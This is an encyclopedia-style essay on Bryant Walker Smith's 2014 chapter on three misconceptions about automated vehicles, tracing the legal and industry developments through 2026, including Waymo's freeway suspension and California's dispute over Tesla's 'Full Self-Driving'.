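# Bryant Walker Smith's "A Legal Perspective on Three Misconceptions in Vehicle Automation"

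## The chapter and its background, 2010 to 2014

*A Legal Perspective on Three Misconceptions in Vehicle Automation* (2014) is an eight-page book chapter by Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who also trained as an engineer. It is about automated driving, in which a computer system steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the road for all or part of a trip. Smith argues that the public holds three mistaken beliefs about automated vehicles, and that the experts who correct those beliefs leave out something important. He thinks both the mistakes and the corrections can lead to bad policy.

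The US Department of Transportation ran a large research programme on automated driving in the 1990s but ended it in 1998, and American transport agencies then mostly lost interest. Military funding revived the subject. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, staged a contest for computer-driven vehicles in 2004, which no entrant finished. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 the contest moved to an urban setting with intersections, merging traffic and traffic laws (Peck, Fatehi and colleagues, 2015, *The SDVs Are Coming!*). Google announced its self-driving cars in October 2010. Nevada passed the first state statute on such vehicles in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012.

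Smith holds a civil engineering degree from the University of Wisconsin and law degrees from New York University, according to Governing's contributor profile, *Bryant Walker Smith*. He ran Stanford's programme on the legal aspects of automated driving and taught the first course on the topic. By 2014 he had joined the law faculty of the University of South Carolina.

*Road Vehicle Automation*, edited by Meyer and Beiker (2014), grew out of a workshop that the Transportation Research Board, a division of the US National Academies, held at Stanford on 15–19 July 2013. Smith was one of its chairs. The workshop drew 335 people from 15 countries, up from 125 people at the first workshop in Irvine, California, the year before, and the organisers had to close registration nearly a month early. Google and Bosch gave rides on a nearby freeway in their research vehicles, and working groups drafted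 46 statements of needed research. Most of the presenters then turned their talks into papers for the book. In *New Book*, a blog post on the volume, Smith notes that his chapter expands a talk he had been giving since 2013.

### The picture Smith attacks

When Smith spoke about automated vehicles, he found that many audiences already had a particular car in mind. It could drive itself on any road and in any weather while its occupants, if any, slept in the back. It coordinated with other cars by exchanging electronic messages. It was also almost ready for sale, or would have been "if not for those darn lawyers". Smith denies that this is a straw man, but he cites no survey of what the public believed. His evidence comes from his own audiences, a radio interview and press coverage.

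Smith discusses the three misconceptions under the headings of capability, deployment and connectivity. For each, he states the myth, gives the correction that experts usually offer, explains why that correction is incomplete, and draws the legal implication.

The myth about capability is that cars will soon drive themselves everywhere. Experts reply that computers will take over from human drivers gradually. Smith thinks this reply overlooks small, slow vehicles on restricted routes, which could operate without a driver much sooner and may not fit laws written for cars. The myth about deployment is that the technology is ready to sell, and experts reply that turning a research vehicle into a product is a long process. Smith objects that pilot projects and invitation-only releases belong to neither stage, while laws tend to be written for one or the other.

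The myth about connectivity is that self-driving vehicles navigate by communicating with each other. Experts respond by distinguishing "automated" vehicles from "connected" ones. Smith agrees that research vehicles mostly drove without such communication, but he expects automated vehicles to depend on remote updates and to send data back to their makers. He thinks this could expand what makers owe to people their products injure. All three arguments lead him to expect transport to shift from products people buy to services companies run.

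The chapter draws on Smith's other work from the same years: 2013 blog posts on driverless carts and planning for obsolescence, and a law review article, "Proximity-Driven Liability". Its discussion of the complaint about lawyers relies on his study of whether automated vehicles were legal.

### Levels of automation

Experts who wanted a more exact description than the popular one used levels of automation, which are scales that classify driving systems by how the human and computer divide the driving task. Three scales were important in 2014. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) developed the earliest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, included a five-level scale in a policy statement in May 2013. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, issued a six-level scale in January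 2014, and Smith took part in that work. The scales correspond roughly as follows.

| SAE, 2014 | BASt | NHTSA, 2013 | Division of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver only | 0, no automation | The human drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Assisted | 1, function-specific | The system steers or controls speed; the human does the rest |
| 2, partial | Partially automated | 2, combined function | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road |
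| 3, conditional | Highly automated | 3, limited self-driving | The system also watches the road; the human takes over on request |
| 4, high | Fully automated | 3 or 4 | The system drives under set conditions and needs no human to take over |
| 5, full | No equivalent | 4, full self-driving | The system drives wherever a human could |

For a lawyer, the important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Below it, a person is supposed to be watching the road, so a traffic code written for human drivers still applies to someone. Level 4 doesn't require even a person on standby, and the vehicle must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, on its own. SAE's scale has outlasted the others. The current version, dated April 2021 and written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, keeps the six levels, clarifies the difference between levels 3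 and 4, and defines terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

### Three bodies of law

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. NHTSA writes safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, so a new model needs no government approval before it goes on sale. If a vehicle later proves to pose an unreasonable risk, the agency can seek a recall. State vehicle codes set the rules for who may hold a licence, which vehicles need registration and how people must behave on the road.

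Under product liability law, the sellers of a defective product are liable for harm it has caused, usually in state court and under state law. A driver who carelessly causes a crash is separately liable for negligence. Automated driving complicates this division of liability because the vehicle's manufacturer now makes decisions that the driver used to make.

Smith had begun to sort these questions in October 2012 with Tom Michael Gasser, a German government lawyer. Their magazine article, which Smith lists as *Language, legality and liability*, covers first how to define automated driving, then whether it is lawful, and then who pays for the harm.

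### "Probably legal"

Smith answered the second of those questions at much greater length in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, a paper of more than a hundred pages that he released in November 2012 and revised for the *Texas A&M Law Review* in 2014. He was writing against the common assumption that such vehicles were illegal. In a blog post of the same title, he complains about a Wikipedia statement that autonomous cars were illegal on most public roads and a *New York Times* opinion piece that declared driverless cars illegal in all fifty states.

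Smith starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless something prohibits it. He therefore looks for a prohibition in an international treaty, NHTSA's regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and finds none that rules out automated driving as such. His conclusion depends a good deal on that principle. Someone who thinks a dangerous novelty needs permission first would conclude from the same sources that automated driving is not yet allowed.

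The United States ratified the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic in 1950, a year after its signing. Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. It mentions animals because the drafters were harmonising customs for roads that cars still shared with horses and herds. No state legislature can repeal the rule, since a treaty ranks as federal law.

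Smith answers it with two arguments. The easier one is that a person can start and stop a research vehicle and intervene at any point, so the vehicle has a driver who is able to control it. The other is that even a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel would probably satisfy the treaty, provided that it drove at least as safely, sensibly and lawfully as a person. Smith argues that it would then be under control in the sense that matters, and that the law could treat a human, a computer or a company as its driver. This second argument requires a broader reading of the treaty. It turns a rule about what a driver can do into a rule about how a vehicle performs, and Article 1 defines a driver as a "person", as Smith had pointed out in *Backseat Driving* (2012).

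Smith found that NHTSA's regulations did not generally prohibit automated vehicles or burden them in particular, with the possible exception of one rule on emergency flashers.

State codes were messier, because they assume a licensed human who exercises judgement. California's code, for instance, makes it reckless driving for a "person who drives" to disregard safety wilfully, and it was unclear who that person would be. Peck and colleagues, summarising the study, list the candidates that Smith draws from state definitions:

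- the person who starts the automated driving or gives the vehicle its instructions
- an owner who lets someone else drive
- whoever is sitting where a driver could intervene

The study also explains why Smith objects, in a footnote to the 2014 chapter, to talk of "legalising" automated vehicles. Such talk was common; Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are 'Probably' Legal* (2013), for example, repeated a newspaper report that only Nevada had given driverless cars "the legal green light", and only for testing. Smith responded by comparing Nevada with Arizona. If the statutes had lifted a ban, automated vehicles would have been lawful in Nevada and unlawful in Arizona, but Nevada was actually stricter. It required both the vehicle and its operator to register specially with the state, while Arizona had no such requirements because a similar bill had failed there.

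Smith saw some value in the new statutes. They set basic safety requirements and reduced doubt, since "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal". They could also establish who the driver was, though not always easily. An early draft of Nevada's regulation gave the technology the rights and duties of a driver. A later draft assigned them to the person who causes the vehicle to engage its automated mode, even if that person is outside the vehicle. Smith wondered whether officials could lawfully name a human driver for a vehicle that the statute describes as driving itself.

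Many legal questions remained uncertain. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel, though not to steer with it, so a driver there might have to do more than the automation needed. The District of Columbia required a driver's "full time and attention". Rules on following distance might apply to platoons, which are convoys of trucks or cars that automation holds close together. Every state also required drivers to be reasonable or prudent. Courts had always applied those words to a human decision after the event, and would now have to apply them to decisions that designers had made years earlier.

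Smith later said more bluntly that the question came down to "interpretation or enforcement discretion", in a press interview that appears in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*. A state that welcomed automated driving might well decide that its laws already allowed it, and a hostile state would probably decide the opposite. This is a sizeable concession, because it makes "probably legal" partly a forecast of how officials will behave.

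### How the conclusion has worn

In an early check of Smith's reasoning, Peck and colleagues applied it to Minnesota law. They concluded that the law already permitted self-driving vehicles, but still urged the state to make changes to prepare for them.

The treaty argument met more resistance. Smith's 2020 essay *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes years of debate at the United Nations forum that administers the Geneva Convention and its successor, the Vienna Convention of 1968. The Vienna Convention has a nearly identical driver rule but does not bind the United States. Governments interpreted the rule in three ways. Under the strictest reading, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, and at least some automated driving has no such person. Under a looser reading, a human who can choose the destination or tell the vehicle to stop is enough. Under the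 third, the rule does not apply because the drafters never contemplated automation. Smith's 2012 reading was one of several positions, and the strict view appealed most to civil-law countries that had written the Vienna text into their own codes.

The forum's compromise was to amend the Vienna Convention so that the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic law. The forum deliberately left open whether this changes the rule or only confirms what it always meant. The amendment took effect in July 2022. It gives the United States no new text to rely on, and the Geneva Convention is in practice impossible to amend, so the American position still rests on interpretation. Smith had correctly predicted in his blog post that the technology would influence how the treaty was read far more than the treaty would influence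 the technology.

The most thorough test is a study of state law, *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* (2025), by Hubbard and Starger, law professors at the University of Baltimore. They reviewed about 70,000 Maryland laws and found 303 that needed reform, plus 539 that depended on the words "driver" or "operator", according to The Regulatory Review's *State Laws Neglect the Needs of Automated Vehicles* (2024). For example, a rule that school bus drivers must pass medical examinations and wear seat belts has no obvious meaning for a bus without a driver. Hubbard and Starger multiply Maryland's total of 842 by fifty to estimate that at least 42,100 state laws nationwide need work. The estimate depends on their claim that Maryland is typical.

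None of this refutes Smith, because Hubbard and Starger count laws that are unclear or ineffective when applied to automated vehicles, not laws that forbid them. Smith himself had said that state codes might complicate automated driving, and had recommended that each state examine how its code would apply. But Hubbard and Starger's work does undermine any comfort a reader might take from "probably legal", because a vehicle can be lawful on the road even when the rules meant to keep it safe apply to no one.

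Hubbard and Starger think that new definitions of "driver" and "operator" would fix more than 80 per cent of the problem laws. But the states that have tried this disagree about who the driver is. Some name the owner or registrant, others name the automated driving system itself, and most states have done nothing. Hubbard and Starger doubt that the states will converge on their own, and they see no political will in Washington to override thousands of state laws. They propose instead that federal agencies write model rules and pay states to adopt them, as already happens with commercial driving licences.

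## Capability: where vehicles can drive themselves, 2012 to 2026

In early 2012 Google released a video of Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, travelling around town in the driver's seat of one of its research cars. The car was a Toyota Prius fitted with a spinning laser scanner and other electronics, and the route included a Taco Bell parking lot. The video showed one successful trip, so viewers could not tell from it how often such trips go wrong. Smith notes that it had drawn more than five million views by 2014, and he thinks it reinforced the popular belief in a car that could go anywhere by itself.

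Automotive experts expected a gradual shift to automated driving, and their levels of automation focus on the intermediate stages. NHTSA had begun a study with General Motors, Google and others that covered only these stages, which Smith calls the "mushy middle". The major carmakers had mostly promised only that, within a few years, their cars could drive themselves in some environments.

Smith largely agreed with the experts about cars. In a press interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Ready for a self-driving car?*, he predicted that driver assistance would increase in the near term and that technology would become "something of a copilot". He complained that people who thought only about cars had overlooked another kind of vehicle.

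### Carts before cars

In a September 2013 blog post, *Driverless Carts Are Coming Sooner Than Driverless Cars*, Smith pointed to automated shuttles that could already carry passengers along set local routes at bicycle speeds. In the chapter, which develops this point, he doubted that two-ton cars would be crossing cities unsupervised at 30 miles per hour "any time soon", but he thought that slow, light driverless vehicles, confined to one area and centrally supervised, were nearing the market. He had in mind shuttles for airports, campuses, city centres and retirement communities, and small robotic "trucklets" for deliveries.

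These limits make the engineering easier. Low speed and low weight reduce the harm a crash can do: a one-ton shuttle at 15 miles per hour carries an eighth of the kinetic energy of a two-ton car at 30. Confinement to one area leaves the developer fewer junctions, road layouts and kinds of traffic to prepare for. Central supervision provides help in situations the developer didn't prepare for. A car in fast traffic often can't stop safely to wait for help, but Smith argues that a vehicle with these limits could, in most unusual situations, reach a minimal risk condition simply by stopping and asking for it.

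Smith also saw risks in the carts. Because they are cheaper to develop than cars, he expected them to attract more developers, "credible or otherwise", as he wrote in the 2013 post. He thought laws written for cars could either block the carts or leave officials unprepared for them.

### An operator and a category

A car that drives itself only on freeways fits existing vehicle codes fairly well because a licensed person is sitting in it, even if that person's duties are unclear. Smith contrasts it with a driverless shuttle that an engineer places in service, a passenger summons through an automatic dispatcher, and a technician oversees from a remote facility. Some of the new state laws defined the operator as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage", which arguably describes all three people.

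None of them makes a convincing driver. The engineer may have gone home by the time the shuttle runs a red light. The technician may be watching several vehicles and be unable to steer any of them. The passenger has only picked a destination. If the law treats passengers as operators, they presumably need a licence, which would exclude people like Mahan. Smith adds that the shuttle may have no legal operator.

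The other difficulty, which would exist even with a person at the controls, is that a shuttle is not obviously a car. The federal Vehicle Safety Act covers vehicles "manufactured primarily for use on the public streets, roads, and highways". In applying that phrase, NHTSA had used top speed as a rough test and had also considered whether state law would allow the vehicle on public roads. States disagreed about what counts as a public road, so a university planning a shuttle would have to work out the legal status of every path the shuttle used or crossed.

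Smith considers a shuttle with a top speed of 15 miles per hour. NHTSA might decide that it is not a "motor vehicle", so that no federal safety standard applies. It might instead treat the shuttle as a low-speed vehicle, which has a lighter standard, or apply the full standards for ordinary motor vehicles. The low-speed class covers top speeds between 20 and 25 miles per hour. Read literally, that definition excludes a 15 mph shuttle built for public streets, which could then face stricter rules than a faster vehicle. State registration and licensing rules added their own categories for golf carts and similar vehicles, and a shuttle might fall into several of them or none.

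### What became of the carts

In May 2014 Google unveiled something close to what Smith had described, a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In October 2015 Mahan rode alone in one through Austin, Texas. In an interview about a California bill, published in Stanford CIS's *Sorry, Google*, Smith was still forecasting that driverless vehicles would at first operate "only at slow speeds in simple environments in specific communities". But Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, retired the prototype in 2017 and moved to Chrysler minivans that could travel at normal road speeds.

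Automated shuttles had many trials but little lasting business. The European Union's CityMobil2 project ran them in several cities between 2014 and 2016, including La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. Two French manufacturers, EasyMile and Navya, then supplied trials around the world, usually with an attendant on board. Shuttles with attendants weren't driverless, and the attendants' wages used up the savings that might have paid for the vehicles. In an interview in Stanford CIS's *Will Brooklyn's New Autonomous Cars 'Turn Us Back To The 1950s'?*, Smith said of such vehicles, "It's an expensive bus, or a really expensive golf cart." Local Motors, the American maker of a shuttle called Olli, closed in January 2022, and Navya entered receivership a year later.

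Stopping can also endanger passengers. In February 2020 an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked abruptly at about 7 miles per hour and threw a passenger from her seat. NHTSA suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles in the United States while it investigated.

Driverless delivery carts did somewhat better. In February 2020 NHTSA granted Nuro, a Californian company, the first federal exemption for a driverless vehicle. Its R2 had a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for people, so the agency classed it as a low-speed vehicle and exempted it from rules on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras. The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. That December, California gave Nuro the state's first permit for commercial driverless service. In 2024, however, Nuro shifted to licensing its driving system to other companies for use in vehicles including ordinary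 cars.

Delivery robots may be the closest match to Smith's description. He mentioned them in 2013 as even smaller systems that might one day use the road. In 2017, Virginia passed a law allowing them on pavements, and other states followed. They are slow and light, they work within small areas, and remote staff help them when they get stuck. Starship, the best-known operator, has made millions of deliveries, many on university campuses, which Smith had named as suitable places for carts.

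### Cars without drivers

Most driverless passenger rides were in cars. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with no one in the driver's seat. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to a Fortune article that month on the company's crash record. Counts of its territory differ. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas, while *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives 15 cities.

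These cars are considerably safer than Smith's doubts in 2014 suggested they would be. In an independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), they crashed 1.28 times per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 times per million for human drivers.

Smith was right that driverless service would begin in restricted areas with central supervision. Waymo still doesn't offer a car that can go anywhere, so the popular belief he attacked remains false. He also expected the early vehicles to be small and slow, but the largest service uses full-sized cars at city speeds. The sentence about two-ton cars is defensible on a narrow reading, because it concerned cars driving "unsupervised" and Waymo's can call on remote staff. The six years to the Phoenix launch also may not count as "soon". The title of the 2013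 post is harder to defend, because most passenger shuttles still had attendants when Waymo removed its drivers.

Confinement and supervision seem to have mattered more than low speed and low weight. A company could limit where an ordinary car went, support it with a remote helpdesk, and still offer trips fast enough that people would pay for them. An ordinary car also had a legal advantage because its manufacturer had already certified it to the full federal standards. A company that kept the steering wheel and pedals could therefore largely avoid the question of what kind of vehicle it was operating.

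Freeways are the clearest remaining limit. They are harder for an empty car, because stopping in a lane at 65 miles per hour is dangerous. Gradualists expected automation to reach freeways early, which was reasonable for a car with a licensed person on board, since freeways have no pedestrians or crossing traffic. Waymo tested on Californian freeways for years before offering public rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto recounts. A year later, the service covered freeways in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

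On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a restriction to Waymo's permit that halted its freeway service in the state, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the Burlingame incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway service in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. To resume the service, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

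Automated vehicles that stop and ask for help on city streets also depend on someone being free to answer. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in part of San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars requested assistance at once that they overwhelmed the company's remote staff and added to the gridlock. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told senators that a federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this a year earlier. He pointed out that the outage affected only part of one city, where only a couple of thousand automated vehicles were operating, and that a large earthquake or mass evacuation would be far worse.

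### The company as driver

Smith was able to address his question about the shuttle's operator as reporter, or principal drafter, for the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). States appoint the commission's lawyers to write model statutes, which have no force until a legislature adopts them. The act creates a legal role, the "automated-driving provider", for a company that declares to a state that it will be the legal driver of particular vehicles whenever they drive themselves.

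To qualify as a provider, a company must have taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, or registered with the agency as a manufacturer. It must also state under penalty of perjury that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can obey the rules of the road. The act enforces these requirements through vehicle registration. An owner cannot register an automated vehicle, and so cannot use it on public roads, unless a provider has vouched for it.

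The company is the shuttle's only driver unless the engineer, the passenger or the technician deliberately takes over. If the system breaks down on the road, the company remains the driver until a human ends the automated operation. Passengers need no licence for a trip that is automated from start to finish. A car that can drive itself only on freeways still needs a licensed person to drive the rest of the trip.

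Smith put the reasoning more briefly in June 2019, in slides for the CCMTA, the association of Canadian motor transport administrators: "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible." The slides also describe a harder case, in which an automated vehicle reaches a crash scene and waits until someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path, then follows it using its own sensors. Smith asks whether that person is a remote driver. The act excludes remote driving, so the answer depends on where a state draws the line between advising a vehicle and driving it. The act also takes the term "motor vehicle" from each state's existing code, which leaves the 15 mph shuttle in about the same legal position as Smith found it in 2013.

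Legislators in Washington State considered a bill to adopt the act, summarised in the Washington State House of Representatives Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis*. Utah took a different approach. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2019) let the automated driving system itself operate a vehicle and exempted the vehicle from licensing while the system is engaged. For commercial vehicles, the Alabama Legislature's *SB47* (2019) recognises a "remote driver", a person outside the vehicle who can perform the whole driving task. By July 2023, 18 states did not require an operator on board for at least some automated vehicles, eight required one, and five had not addressed the matter, according to the Transportation Policy Research Center's *AV Policy Overview ULC Act* (2023).

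California has moved towards holding companies responsible. Since July 2026, its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no driver to ticket. The freeway order was a stronger measure because it restricted every driverless car the company ran in the state at once, whereas suspending a human driver's licence removes only one driver from the road.

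Federal law has dealt mainly with vehicle design. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" when interpreting its safety standards, and in 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection rules to accommodate vehicles without manual controls. Other standards assume a human driver, so unconventional designs still need exemptions. In August 2025 the agency granted one to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, to demonstrate a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month. A manufacturer can generally sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. Smith notes that NHTSA could make many exemptions unnecessary by changing the standards.

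At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo and Tesla asked for national safety standards to reduce the uncertainty created by differing state rules, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Smith opposed overriding the states, partly because only they can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road. He also rejected the word "driverless", which he had used freely in 2013. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) argued that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are their drivers. He said these companies leave some work to local emergency crews, including moving stuck vehicles and waking passengers sleeping in the back.

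## Deployment: from research vehicle to product, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 Smith took part in a radio discussion of driverless cars. The first guest, a reporter, said that "the technology is here" and that people could have driverless cars right away. Smith replied that the cars under discussion were research vehicles. Nobody had designed them to drive unsupervised in the full range of situations at a reasonable level of risk, or shown that they could. After a break, the host reminded listeners that the technology was "in fact available" and wondered why they didn't have it yet.

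Smith tells this story because the host's question follows from the mistake. People who think driverless cars are ready, but see that nobody can buy one, assume that someone is holding them back. They blame consumers for rejecting the cars, governments for failing to "legalise" them, or lawyers for blocking them. Smith's own explanation was that no such product existed.

Automotive experts compared how research and production vehicles are used and maintained. Trained technicians maintain and update a research vehicle, and they operate it only on certain roads in certain conditions. A production vehicle goes to owners with little training, who neglect and abuse it for two decades in almost any driving situation. Carmakers therefore spend years developing and testing a model and certifying it to detailed public and private standards.

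Nevada's number plates reflect this distinction. Plates for autonomous vehicles carry an infinity symbol and are red for test vehicles. Smith writes that all other autonomous vehicles would "one day" get green plates. The website Robohub also published this part of the chapter as *Deploying automated vehicles* (2014).

### The yellow plate

Smith accepted that research vehicles were not products, but he doubted that every vehicle would be clearly one or the other. He suggested a metaphorical yellow license plate for those in between. Low-speed shuttles would probably start as pilot projects, which carry real passengers while the developer is still learning. Volvo intended to put 100 automated cars on public roads in Gothenburg, Sweden, by 2017. Internet companies were used to releasing unfinished "beta" software to invited users, and might do the same with cars they could update. Someone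 who modifies her own car and drives it to work is both testing it and using it.

American law was based on a simpler path from research to production, sale, resale and disposal, and it attached consequences to particular dates. A manufacturer's federal safety certification covers a vehicle only as originally built. In injury cases, state courts often look to the date when a consumer first bought the product. Suppose a car is built and sold in 2021, receives new driving software in 2024 and crashes in 2026 with that software steering. Both the certification and the usual test of whether the product was defective when sold would apply to the car as it was in 2021, before the new software was written.

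Google was fitting its equipment to other companies' cars, and those companies did not want to be liable for the results. Carmakers persuaded Florida and Michigan, but not California, to limit their liability when a third party converts a vehicle, unless the defect was already there when the vehicle was built. Smith thought these provisions largely restated existing tort law, under which a manufacturer generally is not liable for a defect that someone else introduced later. He found it "rather striking" that one side had pushed so hard for them and the other had fought them. The provisions also did not cover what became the more important case, in which the manufacturer itself keeps changing the car after selling it.

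### Planning for obsolescence

Smith also worried about how automated vehicles would age. The mechanical parts might last much longer than the automation. Second-hand buyers would find a variety of proprietary systems, with different abilities and limits that they could not guess from the driver's seat. Some of the companies that designed and supported the vehicles would no longer exist while the vehicles were still in use.

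He had set out the problem in an October 2013 blog post, *Planning for the Obsolescence of Technologies Not Yet Invented*. It begins with early twentieth-century cars, which he calls "essentially beta products". A trade magazine explained in 1901 that a manufacturer whose axles kept breaking would fit slightly thicker ones to the next batch, and repeat this until the axles held. In a famous 1910 lawsuit over a Buick, an engineer testified that the only way to learn how a car performed was to read the customers' complaints.

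Smith expected early automated products to be reasonably safe by the standards of their day. He feared that isolated accidents would cause a panic and delay safer technology. He also feared that the early products would still be in use years later, when they were much less safe than newer ones. The average American car was already more than ten years old. Regulators had not treated old cars as defective merely because they lacked a newer safety feature. For example, NHTSA required electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, only on new vehicles.

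Smith's remedy was to give companies and regulators the means to retire old products. Companies could design products that they had the technical ability and legal right to update remotely or, in extreme cases, disable. When a company uses these tools to retire an obsolete product, Smith calls it "private repose". The name plays on statutes of repose, which bar lawsuits once a fixed period has passed. A 1994 federal statute, for example, generally frees the maker of a small aircraft from liability after 18 years, even though the aircraft may still be flying. Under private repose, the company avoids future liability because nobody is using the dangerous product any more. Smith developed the idea in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013), which argues that uncertainty about liability could lead companies to keep more control over what they sell.

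The method of retiring old cars determines who pays for it. A recall puts the cost on the manufacturer and, through prices, on its future customers. If a state refuses to renew the registration of old vehicles, their owners pay, and Smith asked how losing its only car, however substandard, would affect a poor rural family. If the vehicles stay in use, the burden falls on the people they injure. Smith preferred leases, subscriptions and services, because a company that keeps control of a vehicle can manage its risks and recover the cost over time. Governments could also require insurance and bonds, and require companies to take back old products.

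The bonds matter because private repose depends on the manufacturer still existing. A bankrupt manufacturer can neither update its cars nor compensate people for switching them off. A solvent one has an incentive to retire usable cars early and sell their owners new ones. Smith acknowledged concerns about fairness, privacy, security and market entry, but did not specify in the post who would decide that a product had become obsolete.

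### What happened to the in-between vehicles

Volvo scaled back its project, called Drive Me, before it reached the public. In December 2017 the company handed cars to the first two families in the Gothenburg area, but the cars had only driver assistance, which the drivers had to supervise. Volvo now planned to involve up to 100 people over the following four years and to sell a car that could drive itself by 2021. It missed that date too. Smith had expected the deployment to fall between research and product, but the experts' warning about the long path from one to the other applied even to it.

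Other examples fit Smith's description better. Waymo began its passenger service near Phoenix in 2017 with invited members of the public. Comma.ai, a small Californian company, planned to sell a kit that would let owners automate some of the driving in their existing cars. It cancelled the kit in 2016 after NHTSA asked for evidence that it was safe, then released the software free for people to install themselves.

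The largest example came from Tesla, which in October 2020 began letting selected customers try unfinished software called "Full Self-Driving". Federal regulators said they would "monitor the new technology closely", according to Fortune (2020). The software could park, keep to a lane, drive on highways and stop at red lights, but the customer had to watch the road throughout. By the end of 2022 Tesla was offering the beta to every North American buyer who had paid for the option.

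### Customers as test drivers

California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to hold a permit, train their test drivers, carry insurance and report crashes. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that these rules did not apply to its software because it was a level 2 driver assistance feature. In December 2021 Smith argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that the rules did apply.

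California's statute defines autonomous technology as technology with the "capability" to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. This definition lets a company argue that its test car is not autonomous because a human always monitors it. Uber made this argument in 2016 about cars it was testing in San Francisco. In *Uber must follow California's laws*, Smith called it "textually plausible but contextually untenable", because the legislature had written rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would cover nothing under Uber's reading. The DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's cars within days.

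Smith got around the wording by separating the ability to drive from the ability to drive safely. He compared an unfinished system to a child who can make a car go but shouldn't be trusted with one. He also distinguished a system's functional level, what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agreed with Tesla that its software was functionally driver assistance, but the company called it "full self-driving" and was plainly working towards a system that would fit that name.

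In 2016 Smith distinguished Tesla's cars from Uber's, which were on the road so that the company could develop them. Tesla's were there mainly because their owners wanted to go somewhere, and Tesla did not then call them self-driving. By 2021 Tesla was using the term, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had explained that internal testing could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions, "hence public beta". Tesla told participants to keep their hands on the wheel because the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". California's statute requires much the same of test drivers, and it lets a manufacturer use employees, contractors or "other persons" it designates. Smith concluded that Tesla's customers were test drivers.

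Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, that the software qualified as level 3 or 4 technology whatever Tesla called it. Smith's argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how well the software drove. Its weakness is that a company's legal duties then depend partly on its ambitions and choice of words. A more discreet company could put the same software on the same roads, describe it as assistance, and have a stronger case that the rules didn't apply.

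The DMV had considered the beta to be outside its testing rules. By January 2022 it was "revisiting" that opinion, Hawkins reported, but it later acted against Tesla's advertising instead. The classification was still in dispute in early 2026, when Tesla maintained in a California rulemaking that its level 2 vehicles should stay outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. Tesla also opposed Waymo's proposal to stop level 2 services from using words such as "driverless" and "robotaxi".

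### The name "self-driving"

By November 2023 the DMV had filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. Smith was an expert witness for the DMV, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*, and his article *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (August 2025) should be read with that role in mind. The article argues that developers and regulators broadly agree, and Tesla itself has agreed, that "self-driving" refers only to a system whose user need not pay attention. Tesla's own usage is the most useful evidence here because it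 does not depend on trusting Smith or the DMV.

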